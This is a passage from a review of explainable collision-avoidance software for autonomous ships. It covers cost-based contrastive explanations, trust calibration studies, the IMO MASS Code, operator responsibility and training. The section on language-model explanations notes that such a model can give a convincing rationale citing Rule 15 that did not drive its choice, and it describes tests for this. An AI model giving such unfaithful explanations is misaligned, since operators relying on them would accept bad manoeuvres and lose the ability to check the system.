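1. **Choose the foils.** One is always the original route. The other must have a given characteristic, such as a port turn, a lower speed or a course closer to the original route. Of all the candidates with that characteristic, the software takes the cheapest.
2. **Compare the costs.** The software keeps only the costs that are lower for the proposed manoeuvre than for the foil.
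3. **Select one reason.** Of those, it takes the cost with the largest difference.
4. **Translate it.** A cost of 12 means nothing to an officer, so the software replaces it with a related measure and inserts that into a prepared sentence. Collision risk becomes the distance at the closest point of approach, for instance, and COLREGs compliance becomes a rule number.

The display shows the proposed route in white, the alternative in orange and the original in faint red, with explanations in boxes beside the map. The software simulates the traffic ahead until the planner first departs from the route, and explains that future decision so that the supervisor has time to read.

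#### Turning or slowing down in the crossing encounter

In this example, the planner makes its decision ten minutes into the crossing encounter. The costs below are invented, and three of the seven are zero for simplicity. As before, the distances are calculated as if own ship turns or slows instantly.

| | Hold course and speed | Turn 30° to starboard | Slow to 6 knots |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Collision risk | 60 | 12 | 8 |
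| Breach of the COLREGs | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Departure from planned course | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Departure from planned speed | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| **Total cost** | **90** | **27** | **33** |
| Closest approach (nautical miles) | 0.71 | 1.60 | 1.79 |

The software proposes the turn to starboard because it has the lowest cost. For the foil "lower speed", the software might also have considered 9 knots, which gives a closest approach of 1.20 miles. If that option had a cost of 42, the software would choose 6 knots, which has a lower cost.

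Compared with holding course, the turn reduces the collision-risk penalty by 48 and the COLREGs penalty by 30. The explanation gives collision risk as the reason because its reduction is larger, and the operator reads: "Turning 30° to starboard instead of holding course increases the closest approach from 0.71 to 1.60 miles."

The turn has a lower penalty than slowing down only for departing from the planned speed, so the explanation reads, "Turning 30° to starboard instead of slowing to 6 knots keeps the planned speed of 12 knots."

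This explanation gives the planner's real reason, since it comes from the costs the planner used, and so avoids the fidelity problems of a surrogate. But it omits that slowing down would leave more room than the turn, 1.79 miles against 1.60, because the second step discards every cost on which the foil does better. A supervisor deciding whether to accept the turn would probably want to know its disadvantage, which a second line could show by stating the foil's main advantage.

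The reason also depends on weights that the operator never sees. If the engineers had set the penalty for slowing down at 18 instead of 25, the total for slowing down would be 26 and the planner would choose it. The stated reason would then be that slowing down keeps the ship on its planned course. The original sentence also leaves out errors in the measured speed. If the other ship is actually making 10 knots, the turn gives 1.24 miles instead of 1.60.

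#### Four officers and four encounters

Jose and colleagues tried the method with four experienced mariners who held, or had held, deck officer certificates at management level. Each watched videos of four encounters, two with one other vessel and two with a pair, which they could pause and rewind, and accepted or declined the manoeuvre proposed in each. Own ship was a fast 8-metre boat in calm water with nothing to run aground on, and the software had the exact position of every vessel.

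All four participants accepted the proposals in both single-vessel encounters. In the first encounter with two vessels, both approaching head-on, three of the four declined. They wanted to contact the other vessels and agree on a manoeuvre that would break a COLREGs rule. None of the planner's costs cover agreements that crews make by radio, so comparing those costs could not have addressed their objection. The fourth participant accepted the proposal and found the comparison helpful in doing so. In the last encounter, one of the four declined.

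In a questionnaire with scales from 0 to 10, the officers were positive about the explanations and about having an alternative to compare. They were less certain that the information was enough to accept or reject a manoeuvre, and Jose and colleagues conclude that this needs more work.

Jose and colleagues also report that explanations increased workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanation in the simplest encounter because the route on the map was clear enough. Another thought that explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. The researchers therefore suggest showing them on request or only in some situations. However, the evidence for increased workload is thin, because it comes mainly from a question about how explanations affected the ability to react quickly, and nobody had to react quickly. The study didn't measure workload directly.

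Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves, but the researchers had chosen its characteristic in advance for each encounter. One said that officers rarely slow down to avoid another ship, so comparisons with a lower speed were unnecessary. That officer would not need the second sentence in the worked example.

The study shows that the method runs and that four officers liked it. Jose and colleagues warn that some of the approval may be due to novelty. Every trial included the explanations, so the study can't show whether officers understood the planner better with them than with the routes alone.

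### Explanations written by language models

Officers could ask their own questions in a conversation, which Jose and colleagues mention as a possible next step. Large language models, which generate text, can have two very different roles in it. In the more limited role, the model only words a reason that other software has calculated. SRPE describes a plan to do this for the Charles River project by training a language model on the surrogate's output and matching explanations. Given the cost table above, such a model could answer "why not slow down?" in plain English, and an engineer could check every number in the answer.

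Some systems use a language model to recommend the manoeuvre as well as explain it. *Navigation-GPT* (2025) builds a system around one to give navigators collision avoidance advice intended to comply with the COLREGs. *Foundation models on the bridge* uses a model that processes both images and text to identify hazards and select a safety manoeuvre, with a short rationale for the remote operator. This approach could account for factors that a cost formula omits, but the rationale is not based on a table of costs. The model can produce a convincing explanation that cites Rule 15 even if the rule did not affect its choice.

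Engineers can test a model's written explanation of a manoeuvre by changing the situation. If the explanation for a turn is that a ship is crossing from starboard, they can remove that ship from the input and run the model again. If the model still turns, the explanation was at best incomplete. If it holds course, the ship did affect the decision, but the engineers still don't know whether the model applied the crossing rule or would have turned for any nearby ship. Moving the ship to the port side, where own ship would normally keep its course, would help distinguish these possibilities.

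## Trust and reliance: when explanations help and when they mislead

A language model can attribute a ship's turn to Rule 15, the crossing rule in the international collision regulations, when the turn had another cause. An officer who finds that explanation convincing may stop checking the system's decisions. Evaluations therefore have to measure what people do after reading an explanation, as well as whether they like or believe it.

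Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will do its job. Lynch and colleagues use a 1992 definition in which trust depends on how predictable and dependable the system is and how much faith the person has in it. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a recommendation or leaving the software in control. An officer who distrusts the software may still rely on it because three other ships need attention.

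Calibrated trust matches the system's reliability, so that people accept its good decisions and reject its bad ones. An operator who trusts the system too much stops monitoring it, while one who trusts it too little overrides good plans, and a needless takeover can be worse than doing nothing. More trust therefore helps only where there was too little. Suppose the software handles ordinary crossings well but often misses small wooden boats. An explanation that makes the operator trust it more in both cases helps with the crossings but makes the missed boats more dangerous.

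Lynch and colleagues describe a model by Hoff and Bashir in which trust comes from a person's general disposition, the situation and experience with the system. They add that teaching people how reliable a system actually is can make them less complacent. Such training does not require explaining any particular decision.

### One hundred recommendations

Researchers can check calibration with signal detection theory, a method for studying how well people tell a signal from noise. Here the signal is a bad recommendation, and the operator detects it by rejecting it.

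In an invented example, a collision avoidance system makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. One operator accepts them all. A calibrated operator rejects eight of the wrong ones and mistakenly rejects five correct ones. A third operator knows the system is right 90% of the time and so accepts 90 recommendations, but picks the 10 to reject at random.

| Outcome | Term in signal detection | Accepts everything | Calibrated | Rejects ten at random (average) |
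|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad advice rejected | Hit | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Bad advice accepted | Miss | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Good advice rejected | False alarm | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Good advice accepted | Correct rejection | 90 | 85 | 81 |
| **Right decisions** | | **90** | **93** | **82** |

The first two operators make almost the same number of right decisions, but the first accepts ten bad manoeuvres, while the calibrated operator accepts two and rejects five good ones. If accepting one bad manoeuvre does as much harm as rejecting 20 good ones, the harm is 200 units for the first operator and 45 for the calibrated one. The first operator would probably also give the highest score on a trust questionnaire.

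The third operator's acceptance rate exactly matches the system's reliability, yet the operator makes the fewest correct decisions. Researchers sometimes compare these two percentages, but the comparison can't establish that trust is well calibrated.

A better measure is sensitivity:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The calibrated operator has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5.6% (5 of 90), so *d′* is 0.84 + 1.59, or about 2.4. For the operator who rejects at random, both rates are 10% and *d′* is zero. An explanation that only raises trust makes people reject less of everything, good and bad. To be useful, it has to widen the gap between the two rates.

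Zhang and colleagues recommend signal detection for this purpose but mix up the terms. They describe a miss as failing to notice abnormal behaviour by the automation, and a false alarm as accepting an inappropriate plan. Both are ways of accepting bad advice. They leave out the other half of the calibration problem, which is wrongly rejecting good advice.

### From explanation to safe use

*Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration* opens with a car that suddenly tells its driver to move into the opposite lane. Most people would refuse, Madsen and colleagues write, because people are reluctant to trust and use advice they do not fully understand. The case for explanations that follows from this has four steps:

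1. An explanation helps the operator understand a decision.
2. An operator who understands the system's decisions trusts it more.
3. An operator who trusts the system more relies on it more.
4. More reliance makes the ship safer.

Relying on a system's advice helps only when the advice is good, since an operator who accepts everything will also accept bad advice. Greater trust also does not always lead to greater reliance. Lynch and colleagues summarise a 2016 study by Sadler and colleagues in which pilots used an automated flight planner. The pilots trusted the planner more when it showed its risk evaluations and reasoning, but accepted its recommendations less often. This could be a good result, because people who can see the reasoning can also see where it is weak, but it would be a bad one if the pilots had rejected sound advice.

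*Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens that found no significant correlation between how much people trusted automation and how much they depended on it. Changing the automation's reliability affected trust more than twice as much as it affected dependence.

Giving reasons can also lead people to rely too much on an AI. In *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024), 90 participants solved traffic route problems with advice from an AI, and those who received reasons for the advice behaved more complacently. The task was not maritime, but Madsen and colleagues similarly saw more passive decisions when they added layers of explanation to a collision avoidance display.

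Studies differ on whether understanding a system leads people to trust it. Lynch and colleagues cite participants who considered it important to know which variables were behind a recommendation and how each was weighted. They also cite a study by Lyons and colleagues in which reliability, predictability and support for the task mattered to participants' trust, while transparency was not prominent. If software often makes poor recommendations, an operator who understands it well should trust it less.

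A sounder argument is that an explanation helps if it enables the operator to recognise and reject the system's bad decisions, regardless of how it affects trust.

### What road vehicles can teach ships

Zhang and colleagues write that explanations improve operators' understanding more consistently than they improve trust. Their main source for this claim is a review of road-vehicle research, so the evidence comes largely from people in simulated cars rather than ship operators.

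Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf (2025), in *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust*, asked what designers of autonomous ships could learn from cars. They searched Scopus and Web of Science for papers from January 2015 to January 2023 and kept 25. Fourteen used driving simulators and eight used videos from the driver's viewpoint. In most studies, participants experienced automated driving with and without explanations, then answered questionnaires. The median sample was 40 people.

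The table is based on the results that Ranjan and colleagues list for each study. An established questionnaire is one that earlier researchers had used, rather than one written for the study.

| Measure | Studies | Effect of explanations | Used an established questionnaire |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Trust | 14 | Significant increase in 5, increase that depended on timing or perceived risk in 2, no significant effect in 7 | 11 |
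| Preference for automated driving | 7 | Significant increase in 4 | 6 |
| Understanding | 6 | Increase in all 6, of which 5 tested its significance | 1 |
| Anxiety | 5 | Significant decrease in 1 | 4 |

The review's text is more positive than its table. Ranjan and colleagues write that understanding improved significantly in all six studies, but their table gives no significance test for the largest, which had 2,586 participants. They also report that anxiety fell significantly in four of the five studies, but the table shows a significant fall in only one.

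The evidence for a contrast between understanding and trust is weaker than Zhang and colleagues suggest. Eleven of the 14 trust studies used established questionnaires, but five of the six studies on understanding used questionnaires written by their own researchers. Participants can easily answer a question about information they have just received in an explanation. The smaller trust studies could also have missed a real effect. No study found that explanations reduced trust.

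In one of the 25 studies, Liu and colleagues (2018) report a result more useful for ships. Drivers who had received an explanation of the car's limitations reacted faster and steered more safely when it failed to act. This is direct evidence of better reliance, because the drivers had to notice that the automation was wrong. Operators might benefit similarly from knowing that wooden boats return weak radar echoes.

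By contrast, Petersen and colleagues (2019) treated less time spent looking at the road as a sign of trust. When given explanations, participants spent less time monitoring the drive and did better at a second task. An operator with six ships could use the time saved on one ship to inspect the other five, but would be less likely to notice a boat that the first ship's software had missed.

Ranjan and colleagues argue that road results should transfer because an autonomous ship is a kind of autonomous vehicle, but they also list important differences. A team often navigates a ship, while a car usually has one driver. Seafarers have specialised training, and their technical skills vary less than the public's. Twelve of the 25 studies concerned fully autonomous cars, whose occupants are more like ferry passengers than supervisors. Participants who could accept or reject a car's plan typically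 had five to ten seconds to decide, while an officer in the crossing encounter has 12.5 minutes after the first ten.

They recommend that a ship's system explain a manoeuvre beforehand and ask permission. The road studies support explaining early. Five of them compared timings, and in the four that included explanations after the manoeuvre, those given before or during it produced more trust. The evidence for asking permission is mixed. Two studies favoured it, two favoured only informing the driver, and one found both equally good. One of the two studies that favoured asking had only eight participants and found that making the decision added to their workload. Asking permission also creates a risk that the operator will approve a bad plan.

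The road studies are therefore more useful for designing maritime experiments than for estimating how much an explanation would affect a trained navigator.

### A confidence figure that changed little

The clearest negative result comes from *When Transparency Fails* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2022), which tested an imperfect decision aid in a collision avoidance task. Following the aid's recommendations led to safer passing distances, but adding a confidence figure to them did not make participants follow the aid more often or steer more safely.

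The same three psychologists published *Transparent systems, opaque results* in 2025. Its second experiment is almost certainly the 2022 experiment with new analyses, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Fifty-six psychology students took part online, on their own computers, for about 45 minutes. Each steered a ship through 40 encounters, 32 of which required a turn. Sixteen seconds into an encounter, the aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. The participant then had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose a turn of 15° or 30°, and could not change speed.

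The aid gave the wrong direction in eight of the 32 encounters. Half the participants saw its confidence as a percentage, and the other half saw only the recommendation.

| | With confidence figure | Without |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct turn advice accepted | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| Wrong turn advice accepted | 60.6% | 51.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and the experiment provides no evidence that the figure helped participants tell good advice from bad. On average, both groups accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice in about 21 or 22 of the 32 encounters, fewer than the 24 they would have got right by accepting all the advice.

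The confidence figures themselves help explain why:

| Difficulty | Encounters | Aid correct | Confidence shown | Advice accepted (both groups) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 9 | 100% | 75–80% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 11 | 73% | 70–74% | 73.4% |
| High | 12 | 58% | 65–69% | 64.3% |

The aid was about 42 percentage points more accurate on easy problems than on difficult ones, but the figure on the screen varied by no more than 15 points. Participants could not have learned from that figure that the aid was always right on easy problems. Even its lowest value, 65%, was a reason to accept the advice unless the participant had a better reason to reject it. A single percentage also can't show which five of the 12 difficult recommendations were wrong.

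This is strong evidence against relying on a confidence figure alone, but weak evidence against explanations that give reasons. The confidence figure gave participants nothing to check. If the aid had shown the speed it had measured for the other ship, they could have compared that speed with the ship's movement on the screen.

Participants depended less on the aid when a problem was hard, apparently because it made more mistakes on hard problems and lost their trust. The psychologists had expected the opposite. But trust explains only part of what people do. In the first experiment in the 2025 paper, with 72 students, trust and acceptance had a correlation of 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for about a fifth of the variation in acceptance.

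That first experiment also tested a different kind of transparency, in which participants learned beforehand that the aid considered passing distance, efficiency and the collision regulations. Compared with participants in an earlier study, where the aid ignored the regulations, they accepted wrong advice less often (68% against 85%) and correct advice to turn left, which goes against the usual rule, more often (61% against 48%). These changes suggest better calibration, but the paper elsewhere gives the earlier figure for left turns as 63%, which would remove the left-turn gain. The aid's calculations had changed as well as the instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the explanation.

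The group had already tested two decision aids, one that considered only the distance between the ships and another that also considered efficiency and procedure (Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020, *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance*).

The data on wrong advice in the second experiment also need caution. The text gives an overall acceptance rate of 56.6%, but the table gives 45.9% for left turns and 53.8% for right turns, which can't average to 56.6%. In the same table, participants who followed wrong advice passed the other ship at more than twice the distance of those who rejected it. Either the table contains an error, or the advice that the researchers classed as wrong was often the safer choice.

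### Should a ship steer as a navigator would?

Trust also depends on the manoeuvre itself. The 2024 decision transparency review cites a 2022 study led by van de Merwe as finding that navigators trust a system that behaves as they would. The review concludes that imitating human behaviour can be an effective design strategy. It also describes Wu and colleagues' proposal to adapt a collision avoidance system to each navigator's appetite for risk.

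When the software manoeuvres as the operator expects, the operator has less to work out, and a departure from the expected manoeuvre is a useful warning. If the ship in the crossing encounter always turned when the operator would have, the operator would notice without any alarm that it was still heading north a minute after the expected turn.

Porathe prefers strict rule-following because it makes a ship more predictable. Navigators handle encounters differently, and crews on other ships can't know whose habits the software has learned. Suppose two identical ships imitate different officers. In the crossing encounter, one turns 10° at once and the other turns 30° after ten minutes. Both turns leave more than a mile of clearance, but the westbound ship's officer doesn't know which to prepare for. If every autonomous ship made the 30° turn at the same point, other crews could learn to expect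 it.

Imitation also makes some errors harder to catch. The calibrated operator in the example rejected eight of ten wrong recommendations. If the software had learned that operator's habits, and six of the ten errors were ones the operator would also have made, the operator could be expected to catch at most four and would trust the software more, even though the ship would be less safe.

Strict rule-following is hard to define because the COLREGs leave much to the officer's judgement. A programmer who fixes a turn of 30° at a certain point has added a rule to the COLREGs. Experienced officers also may not always want the rules followed strictly. In the trial of contrastive explanations, three of four declined a proposed manoeuvre because they wanted to agree by radio on one that broke the rules.

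In ordinary encounters, the two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a good navigator follows the rules. The students who used the decision aid accepted 82% of its recommendations to turn right, as the rules usually require, but only 70% of those to turn left. For these students, following the rules was the same as behaving familiarly, but they had learned the rules just before the task, so their choices are weak evidence about experienced navigators.

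Familiar behaviour doesn't guarantee acceptance either. Lynch and colleagues describe a study of air traffic controllers who rejected a decision aid's advice in 25% of cases even though they agreed with the strategy.

The case for following the rules by default is stronger for a ship in mixed traffic, because other crews must predict what it will do without seeing its display. The supervisor can see the display, which can explain an unfamiliar manoeuvre, so the supervisor could decide whether the ship departs from the rules when there is time. None of the experiments described here compared the two kinds of behaviour with the same officers.

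### Guidance without validation

Zhang and colleagues repeat a wider criticism that most guidelines for improving trust and transparency are based on their authors' experience rather than on tests. They call this "unvalidated guidance" and cite Ranjan and colleagues. Ranjan and colleagues took the point from Omeiza and colleagues' 2021 survey of explanations in autonomous driving, so the criticism was not originally about ships.

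It probably still applies to ships. Ranjan and colleagues also write that researchers have proposed explanation methods for autonomous vessels but have done little to validate their effect on trust. Even the better maritime experiments often had other aims. For example, the experiment by van de Merwe and colleagues with 34 navigators did not examine whether the navigators' trust matched the system's reliability.

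Readers can also take "validated" to mean more than it does. Ranjan and colleagues call a trust evaluation validated if it uses an established questionnaire. Such a questionnaire may measure trust well, but a high score doesn't show that the trust was deserved. Guidance for a ship's display needs evidence that operators using the display reject more bad manoeuvres and still accept the good ones.

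Recent research on automation in general has moved towards that test by measuring how accurately people use advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* finds a benefit from transparency but none from confidence information, which agrees with the result from the collision avoidance task. Three studies from the University of Western Australia, all funded by the same grant, add detail. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), greater transparency improved decision time, workload, trust and the accuracy of use, but feedback designed to calibrate participants' trust did not improve accuracy. This favours showing people the reasons for advice over telling them how well their trust is calibrated.

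*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), however, reports that additional information improved performance only when it accompanied a recommendation, although people without a recommendation studied the information more closely. For ships, this suggests attaching reasons to a proposed manoeuvre instead of adding data to the radar picture. In *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), only participants who scored higher on a measure of attention used the automation more accurately when it was more transparent. If that holds for mariners, an average improvement in a simulator could hide the fact that the display doesn't help some operators.

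Maritime researchers have begun to study how trust changes during supervision. In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance* (2025), Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues used an experiment to model these changes with a Bayesian network. Such a model could help an adaptive display estimate when an operator's trust is rising. The software would also need an estimate of how reliable its own decisions were at that moment to determine whether the display should encourage or discourage that trust.

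## Responsibility and competence: what is asked of the master and the remote operator

If an operator trusts the software too much and the ship collides with another, someone must be held responsible. On a conventional ship that person is the master (the captain), who stays in command even while asleep and another officer keeps the watch. Under IMO's MASS Code, an autonomous ship also has a human master, who is responsible for its safe operation at all times but may work from a remote operation centre. Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, observes that the role of master remains and only its location changes.

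IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code in May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), governments can try it out on cargo ships from 1 July 2026. IMO plans to develop a binding version in 2028, expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030 and wants it in force on 1 January 2032.

IMO has yet to settle how the trial period, which it calls the experience-building phase, will work. Its Maritime Safety Committee is due to restart its working group on the subject at its next meeting, scheduled for 14–18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026).

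The Code covers cargo ships regulated by SOLAS, the main safety convention. These are broadly cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. The Code therefore doesn't automatically apply to *Yara Birkeland*, which sails within Norway, or to the passenger ferry *milliAmpere2*. IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable.

### What the Code asks of people and software

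Because the Code uses modes of operation instead of the four degrees, a ship can switch between autonomous and remote navigation during a voyage. The owner must describe in advance the procedure and criteria for each switch. The table shows the provisions that most affect the people in charge.

| Subject | What the Code asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | "Ample time" and enough information for a person to gain situation awareness and assume responsibility | How many seconds or minutes that takes |
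| Alerts | Where practicable, one alert per situation, with enough information to understand the consequences and choose an action; the master receives alerts at all times | How long before the hazard an alert must come |
| Override | Simple controls, independent of the navigation system, that let a person take over immediately | Whether that person knows what to do next |
| Transfer of control | Control from one location at a time, with a clear indication ashore and on board of where it is | Whether "location" means a whole centre or one workstation |
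| Understandability | Software that is transparent and explainable in all its decision-making | What the two words mean and how to test for them |
| Records | Logs that last at least 30 days and allow a complete reconstruction, including automated decisions where applicable | Whether a log must give reasons or only inputs and outputs |

The rule on transfer deals with one of the failures in the earlier analysis of "take control", where two operators each think the other has taken over. Two colleagues in Horten could still make that mistake if the display shows only that the Horten centre has control.

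Rule 8 of the COLREGs also uses the phrase "ample time", which is no more exact here. The maritime authority that approves a ship has to decide whether, say, 20 seconds is enough. Under another clause, people should be able to take over at any moment "without risk to the outcome of the task", which no real takeover can guarantee. The chapter on software more realistically calls for a takeover within a time that minimises risk and disruption.

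The clause on explainability is meant to give relevant personnel an appropriate understanding of the technology, how its developers built it and how it operates. It mentions auditable methods, data sources and design documents. An owner could meet much of this with a good manual, but that would not help an operator who wants to know why the ship hasn't turned. Other clauses come closer to meeting that need because they call for timely information that lets operators interpret the system's output and check its behaviour. The European Commission drafted a submission to the May 2026 session that described performance standards for AI in navigation and communication equipment as urgently needed.

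The Code is stricter about where the master works. If anyone is on board, the master should be too. This conflicts with the Norwegian plan to move the navigator ashore first and then the master, unless the remaining crew leave with the master. If the Code applied to it, a ship with a maintenance team aboard and its master ashore in Horten would not comply.

### From responsibility to explanation

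Zhang and colleagues' warning that accountability becomes difficult when users can't understand automated decisions suggests a case for explanation that does not depend on trust:

1. The master answers for the ship, including when software steers it.
2. A person can fairly answer only for what they can understand and change.
3. The software must therefore make its decisions understandable while there is still time to change them.

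In the crossing encounter, a remote operator might get 90 seconds' notice. An alarm sounds after 16 minutes and 40 seconds, while the operator is looking at another ship. Own ship is still heading north, and the westbound ship is 1.8 miles away. If own ship turns 30° to starboard within 90 seconds, the two will pass at least a mile apart, again assuming that the ship turns instantly.

The first premise concerns the master, but the operator who hears the alarm may be someone else. The master should also receive the alarm, but has the same 90 seconds and may know even less than the operator about the traffic around that ship. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that the committee saw no need, at this stage, for separate provisions on delegating the master's duties. Each company therefore has to determine which decisions the operator may take alone.

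"Answering for" a ship can also mean being in command of it, paying for the damage or facing punishment. The Code settles only who is in command; as Neves da Luz notes, it does not determine civil or criminal liability. Under the Code, companies that develop or operate the software should also make it auditable and traceable to them. The review by Lynch and colleagues includes accountability among its themes and cites work on errors that start in design. For example, if an engineer set the alarm to sound 90 seconds before the last good moment to turn, the engineer is partly responsible for a late turn. The master answers for the ship in the sense of being in command, but is not the only person who has to answer.

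The second premise is too strict. Masters have long answered for things they could neither understand nor change at the time, such as a watch officer's mistake while the master was asleep. This can be fair because the master could have trained the officer better, left clearer orders or asked to be called earlier. A weaker premise that fits this practice better is that a person can fairly answer for harm only if they had a reasonable chance to prevent it, at the time or earlier.

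The operator may fail even this test, because they chose neither the number of ships nor the timing of the alarm. The manager who accepted 90 seconds as sufficient passes it easily. Whether the master passes depends on whether they could have objected, and the Code preserves the principle of the master's overriding authority.

An operator who can override the system at once may also not know whether it is about to turn by itself. To act well in 90 seconds, the operator needs to know that the other ship is there, which ship will cross ahead and what the software plans to do. The operator can find out later why the software prefers a 30° turn to a 20° one. The argument therefore supports displaying detected ships and planned tracks more strongly than it supports computing an explanation of the choice.

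IMO reports that one government at the May session raised the possibility of a different solution, strict liability for ships with higher levels of autonomy. Under strict liability, an owner pays for damage without anyone having to prove fault. Victims could then be compensated even if nobody had a fair chance to prevent the collision, but the operator would still have only 90 seconds to act.

### What training, procedures and limits could do instead

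The step from the second premise to the conclusion assumes that only the software's explanations can give people a fair chance, but other measures could also help.

A competent operator recognises a crossing from starboard and doesn't need software to explain Rule 15. Operators can also learn in training which boats the sensors tend to miss, but they can't know from training whether the software has detected a particular ship.

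A procedure could replace understanding with a standing order, such as "if the alarm sounds and no planned turn is visible, halve the speed". In the crossing encounter this works. Slowing to 6 knots at the end of the 90 seconds gives a closest approach of 1.06 miles, slightly more than the turn. But suppose the other ship had started 5 miles to the east and 4 to the north, instead of the reverse. The ships would again miss each other by 0.71 miles if nobody acted, this time with own ship crossing ahead. The same order would now cut the distance to 0.28 miles, because it would slow own ship down in the other's path. The operator can follow the order safely only after finding out who crosses ahead. (In the Trondheim takeover experiment, the ferry's automatic stop was what put it in danger.)

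Limits on where the ship may operate directly address the operator's shortage of time. The Code requires every ship to have an "operational envelope", a description of what it can do and under which conditions. When the ship leaves the envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers have planned and assessed. If tests showed that operators needed five minutes before the turn instead of 90 seconds, the alarm in the crossing encounter would have to sound when the other ship was 2.7 miles away. The owner could then keep the ship out of waters where its sensors often detect boats too late to give operators those five minutes.

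This is probably the strongest of the three replies because it doesn't require people to act faster than they can. But it depends on the software detecting that something is wrong, and if the system misses a boat, it won't raise an alarm, whatever waters the ship is in.

Explanations also make blame fairer after an accident, when there is time to study them, though this use does not make the encounter itself safer. Investigators with a full log can work out whether the software missed the other ship or accepted too small a distance, and so whether the fault lay with a sensor, a programmer or the person on watch.

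### Jobs, tasks, skills and risks

Li and Yuen's review examines how autonomous ships affect seafarers' jobs, tasks, skills and risks, and Xiang and colleagues trace how each new technology changes the operator's role. Few people work as remote operators yet, so much of this literature is necessarily about future work. The first Norwegian ships and the Code provide some concrete detail.

The three ships that sail without a chief engineer on board share one engineer ashore, which suggests that there will be fewer jobs. New jobs in a centre on the Oslofjord are also little help to a seafarer from a developing country who loses a job at sea. At the May session, the Cook Islands asked how IMO would ensure a just transition for such seafarers and argued that the Code took too little account of the human element.

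Tasks shift from steering to approving and checking. Under the Code, an autonomous navigation system should not use a new or changed voyage plan until the master has verified and approved it. It should also alert the master when the ship needs to depart from the plan. If every detour around another ship counts as a departure, a master in charge of several ships in busy waters will get a great many alerts. A company can avoid this by setting wide limits for permitted deviation, but then the master hears about fewer of the turns.

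Under the Code, remote operators should train in remote operation and prove their ability, understand the systems in the centre and on the ship, and become familiar with each ship assigned to them. They should also take part in emergency drills. The owner should involve operators in testing the system before it is certified.

Under the Code, companies should consider the risks of fatigue and stress to operators, and design watchkeeping to keep people attentive. The Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator. Each ship needs its own document on minimum crewing, and adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require reassessing the assumptions behind that approval. A company that wanted to try the six-ship concept would have to persuade the authority that its operators could cope.

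### Does a remote operator need sea experience?

Under the Code, remote operators should be qualified to at least the level required by the STCW Convention, the 1978 treaty on the training, certification and watchkeeping of seafarers. The Convention normally requires at least a year at sea before someone can first qualify as a watch officer on a larger ship.

The argument for requiring sea experience is that it develops judgement. COLREGs phrases such as "good seamanship" refer to what experienced mariners would do, and an operator who has never kept a watch may not know what a fishing boat's crew is likely to do next. The operator might also not think to settle an awkward encounter by radio, as officers wanted to do in the trial of contrastive explanations.

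The opposing argument is that remote operation is a different job, done on screens and without the motion of the ship. The Trondheim experiment supports this to some extent, since navigators did no better overall than gamers. But the task in that experiment, taking over a small, slow ferry, usually required little interpretation of the rules or contact with other crews. Experience did make a difference in the 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues.

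The two sides may also mean different things by sea experience. A candidate could learn the COLREGs and ship handling in a classroom and simulator, but it would be harder to learn there how tired crews behave or how poor a radar picture becomes in heavy rain. A fair test would compare experienced mariners with people who had the same training ashore but no sea experience, because the gamers in Trondheim differed from the navigators in both training and experience.

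Even if sea experience is essential, fewer officers may have it in future. Remote centres can now recruit officers who learned on crewed ships, but each ship that loses its crew leaves one fewer place to learn. The Code also allows authorities to count work in a remote centre as sea service when an officer renews a certificate. An officer could therefore qualify at sea, move ashore and keep the certificate for decades without returning. This is reasonable if the benefit of sea experience lasts, but no one has yet worked as a remote operator long enough to show whether it does.

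### Training standards still to come

Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (March 2025) offered a new text for the chapter on people. Its co-sponsors included the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom, the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations and the International Transport Workers' Federation.

The committee agreed to address training, certification and watchkeeping, both on board and ashore, in three steps: general provisions in the voluntary Code, guidance during the experience-building phase, and mandatory standards at a later stage. It also deferred a Saudi Arabian proposal on human-automation interaction to the experience-building phase, so the first version of the Code has no separate provisions on this subject, which is the focus of most of the research in the reviews.

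For now, much depends on the ship's flag state, the country that registers it. Its authority may treat a remote operation centre as directly connected to the bridge, so that existing watchkeeping rules can also apply to people ashore. One delegation objected that there was too little experience with such centres to decide this. The final text leaves the choice to each authority, so two operators at neighbouring desks could work under different rules if their ships fly different flags.
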